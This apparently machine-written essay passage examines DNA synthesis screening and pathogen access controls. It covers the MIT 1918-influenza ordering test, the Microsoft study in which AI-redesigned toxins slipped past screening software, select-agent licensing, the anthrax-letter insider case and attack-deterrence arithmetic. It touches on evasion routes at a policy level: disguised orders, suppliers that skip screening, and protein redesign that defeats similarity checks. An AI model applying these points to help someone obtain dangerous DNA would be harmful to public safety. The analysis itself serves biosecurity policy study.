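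The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' account of a pseudonymous customer at an organisation without a laboratory. Several members also told the researchers that their software had worked and they had recognised the DNA, but they shipped it anyway because the individual pieces were legal and harmless, which left them no legal reason to act on the result.

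Edison and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether most companies failed to detect the DNA or decided not to ask questions. The test is therefore weak evidence of how good the software was, but it does show that voluntary screening, as companies practised it, didn't keep the material from a customer who should have aroused suspicion.

The failures in a second round of orders are harder to excuse. Several weeks after the authorities were expected to have warned the companies, the researchers ordered influenza DNA from eight American firms outside the consortium, this time without disguising it. All eight shipped it, and none verified the customer's identity or reported the order.

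The degree of danger is more disputed. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that thousands of people have the skills to make infectious viruses from commercial DNA. Sceptics reply that laboratory work depends heavily on practical experience that written instructions cannot teach. Edison and colleagues accept that turning DNA into a live virus is harder than obtaining the DNA, and that the 1918 strain is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because people have some immunity from related strains. But they argue that even a 10 percent chance of such a pandemic would mean several million deaths on average.

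The first round measured practices in October 2023, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*. The American policy takes full effect in October 2027, so fixing part of the weakness will have taken four years. An AI company can fix a classifier far faster because the classifier is its own product, whereas this weakness was in the law and in how companies compete.

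### The redesigned toxins

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a test of DNA screening programs in *Science*. They used AI protein-design tools to produce more than 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, mostly toxins, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the programs. The programs look for resemblance to known threats, but an altered protein can lack that resemblance and still, in principle, do the same harm.

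Performance varied a lot between the programs, and some missed many of the altered versions. In the second round, after the developers had patched their software, the programs flagged all but about 3 percent of the dangerous sequences, Epstein and colleagues report. Many altered proteins don't work at all, and the researchers worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed proteins would have been toxic.

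The patch shows that developers can fix a weakness in screening software fairly easily if someone reports it privately first. But the 97 percent figure applies only to the design methods in that study, and newer tools may produce proteins that resemble the originals even less. A patch also protects only the customers of companies that install it. None of the eight firms in the second MIT round caught even undisguised DNA from a famous virus, or at least none acted on it. Better software would have made no difference unless it also changed how those firms responded to alarms.

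Under the new US policy, NIST is to attack both screening programs and suppliers to look for weaknesses, which should make such tests routine. Edison and colleagues had asked for compulsory testing of this kind, which is normal in computer security.

### What screening costs honest customers

Expert time is the largest cost of screening DNA orders. Software can check an order in moments, but someone with a biology degree has to investigate each one it flags. In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed dropping the human review and relying on an automatic comparison with a fixed list. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics said it would catch less than the methods many companies already used. The manufacturers gave up the idea within months.

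The price of synthetic DNA has fallen sharply since then, but expert review has not become cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that software flags 2 percent of orders and each review costs $100 in staff time. Screening then costs an average of $2 per order, which is 0.4 percent of a $500 order but 4 percent of a $50 one. When the US health department asked for comments in 2020, companies told it that screening had become a markedly larger share of their costs. They wanted the government to supply an annotated list of dangerous sequences, which would save each company from investigating the same genes separately.

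There is less evidence on delays and false alarms. Edison and colleagues write that free screening systems produce very few false alarms and negligible delays. Esvelt, a co-author, founded the organisation behind SecureDNA, one of those systems, so an independent measurement would be more convincing. Their claim also covers only the software. A customer whose order raises an alarm has to wait while the company contacts a biosafety officer, the person responsible for laboratory safety at the customer's institution.

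As with AI classifiers on biology questions, a few specialists bear most of this burden. A laboratory that orders genes for brewing yeast may never notice the screening, but one that develops vaccines against regulated viruses can expect questions about many of its orders, and may need an export licence if it works with colleagues abroad. Esvelt expects the new American policy to give biosafety officers a lot of extra work. Universities may also become more cautious than the policy requires, because the whole institution could lose its funding over one careless purchase.

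To reduce the delay, Edison and colleagues propose that researchers who need DNA from a regulated virus register once with the government and receive a digital certificate, which any supplier could check automatically. Suppliers would no longer have to decide for themselves whether a stranger's research is genuine. The certificates would also help with a complaint that Esvelt passed on to the Senate, that manufacturers don't want to sell to unauthorised people but have nobody to tell them who is authorised.

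### Why the least careful seller matters most

A voluntary system rewards companies that skip the checks. If one supplier holds an order for three days to verify the customer and another ships it immediately, honest customers in a hurry will choose the second. Several consortium members told the MIT researchers that they couldn't ask for authorisation without losing business. Dishonest customers have an even stronger reason to avoid the checks, and they need to find only one supplier that doesn't do them.

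Average performance across the industry can therefore be misleading. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen their orders and nine in ten of those would stop a particular dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random gets through with probability

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28

Knowing which suppliers don't screen orders raises a buyer's chance of success, p in the deterrence test, from 0.28 to 1. It also cuts q, the chance of being caught, almost to zero, because a supplier that doesn't screen its orders has nothing to report.

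Some biosecurity groups want to keep attackers from knowing which DNA suppliers screen orders. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that about 80 percent of suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, and that this can be enough if outsiders can't tell which ones do. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets the same figure as a goal for 2030, along with cheap and easy access for legitimate customers.

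The American policy may work against this. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, which scientists need so they know where they may buy. A company missing from the list might still screen carefully, but the list makes it easier to guess which companies don't. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove the problem within the United States, because companies that don't screen could no longer sell there legally.

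France offers some evidence that a legal duty can get companies to adopt screening tools when persuasion has failed. After the authorities publicised in 2024 that French rules covered certain pieces of DNA from listed pathogens, many more companies serving French researchers adopted the tools. According to Edison and colleagues, the same companies had earlier turned down even free ones. Companies without French customers didn't change as much over the same period. However, this evidence shows only that companies installed the tools, and they may not act on the alarms.

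A buyer whom every American supplier refuses could still try one abroad, much as an attacker blocked by a hosted model can try an open-weight one. Chinese companies, which the MIT researchers didn't test, make an estimated 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. But DNA ordered abroad has to cross a border and arrive at an address, so the authorities have a chance to intercept it, which they don't have with a downloaded model.

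### Licences for laboratories and their staff

The second system controls the pathogens themselves. It grew out of a case in May 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, presented his home as a laboratory and ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a national collection. *Pathogen Security* recounts that no American law prevented him from buying them. When he phoned to complain about a late delivery and described his planned experiments, the collection's staff became suspicious and alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

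Congress responded in 1996 with a law on the transfer of dangerous pathogens (*Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*). Two laws passed in 2002, after the anthrax letters, expanded the system into what is now the Federal Select Agent Program. The 2002 laws require the health and agriculture departments to keep lists of "select agents", the germs and toxins that could most seriously threaten people, animals or plants (*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*).

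A laboratory that wants to keep one must register, show that it has suitable facilities and safety procedures, and keep a strict inventory. Every person with access also needs the government's approval. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes the steps:

1. The laboratory's responsible official requests access for the person through a secure government website.
2. The official obtains an identification number for the person from the Department of Justice.
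3. The person fills in a form and provides two sets of fingerprints.
4. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group reviews the file, looking for legal disqualifications such as a serious criminal conviction.

The official and anyone who manages the material need the same clearance. This goes well beyond what AI companies ask of biologists who want looser safeguards. A company can ask for proof of employment, but it can't search a national fingerprint database, and lying to it doesn't carry the same legal consequences as lying to the FBI.

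There is a gap between the two systems. The select agent rules cover complete genomes that can produce certain listed viruses, but mostly not smaller pieces. A scientist at a registered laboratory may need fingerprints on file to work with the 1918 virus, while the MIT researchers bought related DNA without registering with anyone. Esvelt also criticised the government's ranking of pathogens. The 1918 virus isn't in the top tier, which has the strictest security, because in his view the system gives more weight to the danger to laboratory workers than to everyone else.

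### What the rules cost research

In a 2010 *PNAS* study, Dias and colleagues tried to measure the effect on science. They counted papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the rules tightened in 2002, and compared the counts with the US government research funding awarded. For comparison, they also looked at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't a select agent.

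They found that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much after 2002, and that authors left the field faster than they did in *Klebsiella* research.

The field still grew overall. Scientists published more papers on both pathogens, new researchers joined, and more institutions worked together. Research did not become concentrated in a few laboratories that could afford to comply, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but decreased in part of the anthrax research.

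It is hard to say how much of the higher cost came from the rules. The government greatly increased spending on biodefence after the 2001 attacks, and a field can rarely produce as many papers per dollar when its funding jumps. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers triples, output per dollar falls by 70 percent, even if the new rules cost nothing. Some of the money also went into secure buildings and equipment that would be used for years. *Klebsiella* research is a weak comparison because it didn't receive the same surge in funding.

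Counting papers also misses work that matters for defence. A vaccine trial may cost a hundred times as much as a laboratory study and produce one paper, and some government research is never published. The study is good evidence that research on these pathogens became more expensive per paper, but it can't separate the cost of paperwork and background checks from the cost of a rapid expansion. It also doesn't show whether the rules are too strict, which depends on how much safety they provide.

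### The authorised insider

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines and was authorised to handle the bacterium. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

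The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence, matching unusual variants in the spores to a flask in Ivins's charge. In 2011, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that this evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it, and that science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The committee didn't judge the rest of the FBI's case, which included Ivins's working hours and behaviour, and it didn't clear him.

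Some of the lesson for access control holds even if the FBI had the wrong man. The committee agreed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories used for research. The material therefore very probably came from a laboratory, through either someone who worked there or someone who got it from a worker.

Ivins gave his real identity and employer, and he had a good reason to need anthrax. If he did send the letters, no check on identity, employer or purpose would have excluded him. Today's background checks would have to catch someone like him. The attack doesn't show that they fail, because it happened before the 2002 laws.

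Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have had to assess staff's suitability before giving them access and monitor them for warning signs afterwards. This works only if colleagues are willing to report each other. Inventories are less useful for bacteria than for plutonium, because bacteria multiply.

Authorising more people also adds risk, however well the government vets them. If 10,000 people have access and each has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent a year, by the same calculation as for the Mythos Preview partners. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the growth in biodefence research after 2001 could have increased the danger from insiders while the new rules reduced the danger from outsiders.

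### Counting attacks that did not happen

Nobody knows how many attacks either system has prevented. Biological attacks are so rare that even a long period without one is weak evidence that the controls work. Suppose that one serious attack would happen every 25 years on average without controls, and that controls halve the rate. If attacks occur independently, the chance of none in 20 years is e^(−20/25), or about 45 percent, without controls and e^(−20/50), or about 67 percent, with them.

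Individual cases don't settle whether these controls prevent harm either. Alert staff at the collection uncovered Harris's order, but nobody can establish whether he would have hurt anyone. A company that refuses a suspicious DNA order usually doesn't learn whether the customer was a terrorist or a disorganised student. Someone who doesn't order because they expect a check leaves no record.

As with Cobalt Strike, a fall in suspicious orders could also mean that attackers had found another route. Gronvall notes many ways to alter DNA without ordering it. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Screening may still prevent an attack if the other route is much harder.

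This uncertainty helps explain why experts who agree on most of the facts disagree about policy. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that considers screening largely for show, because universities already oversee their scientists. Another group fears an engineered pandemic and wants every order screened. A third supports screening mainly to protect the industry from the liability and lost trust that would follow a disaster, a reason that doesn't depend on how many attackers there are.

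Under the new American policy, screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The government can then count suspicious orders across many suppliers and find out what happened to some of them. Most flagged orders will probably come from honest researchers.
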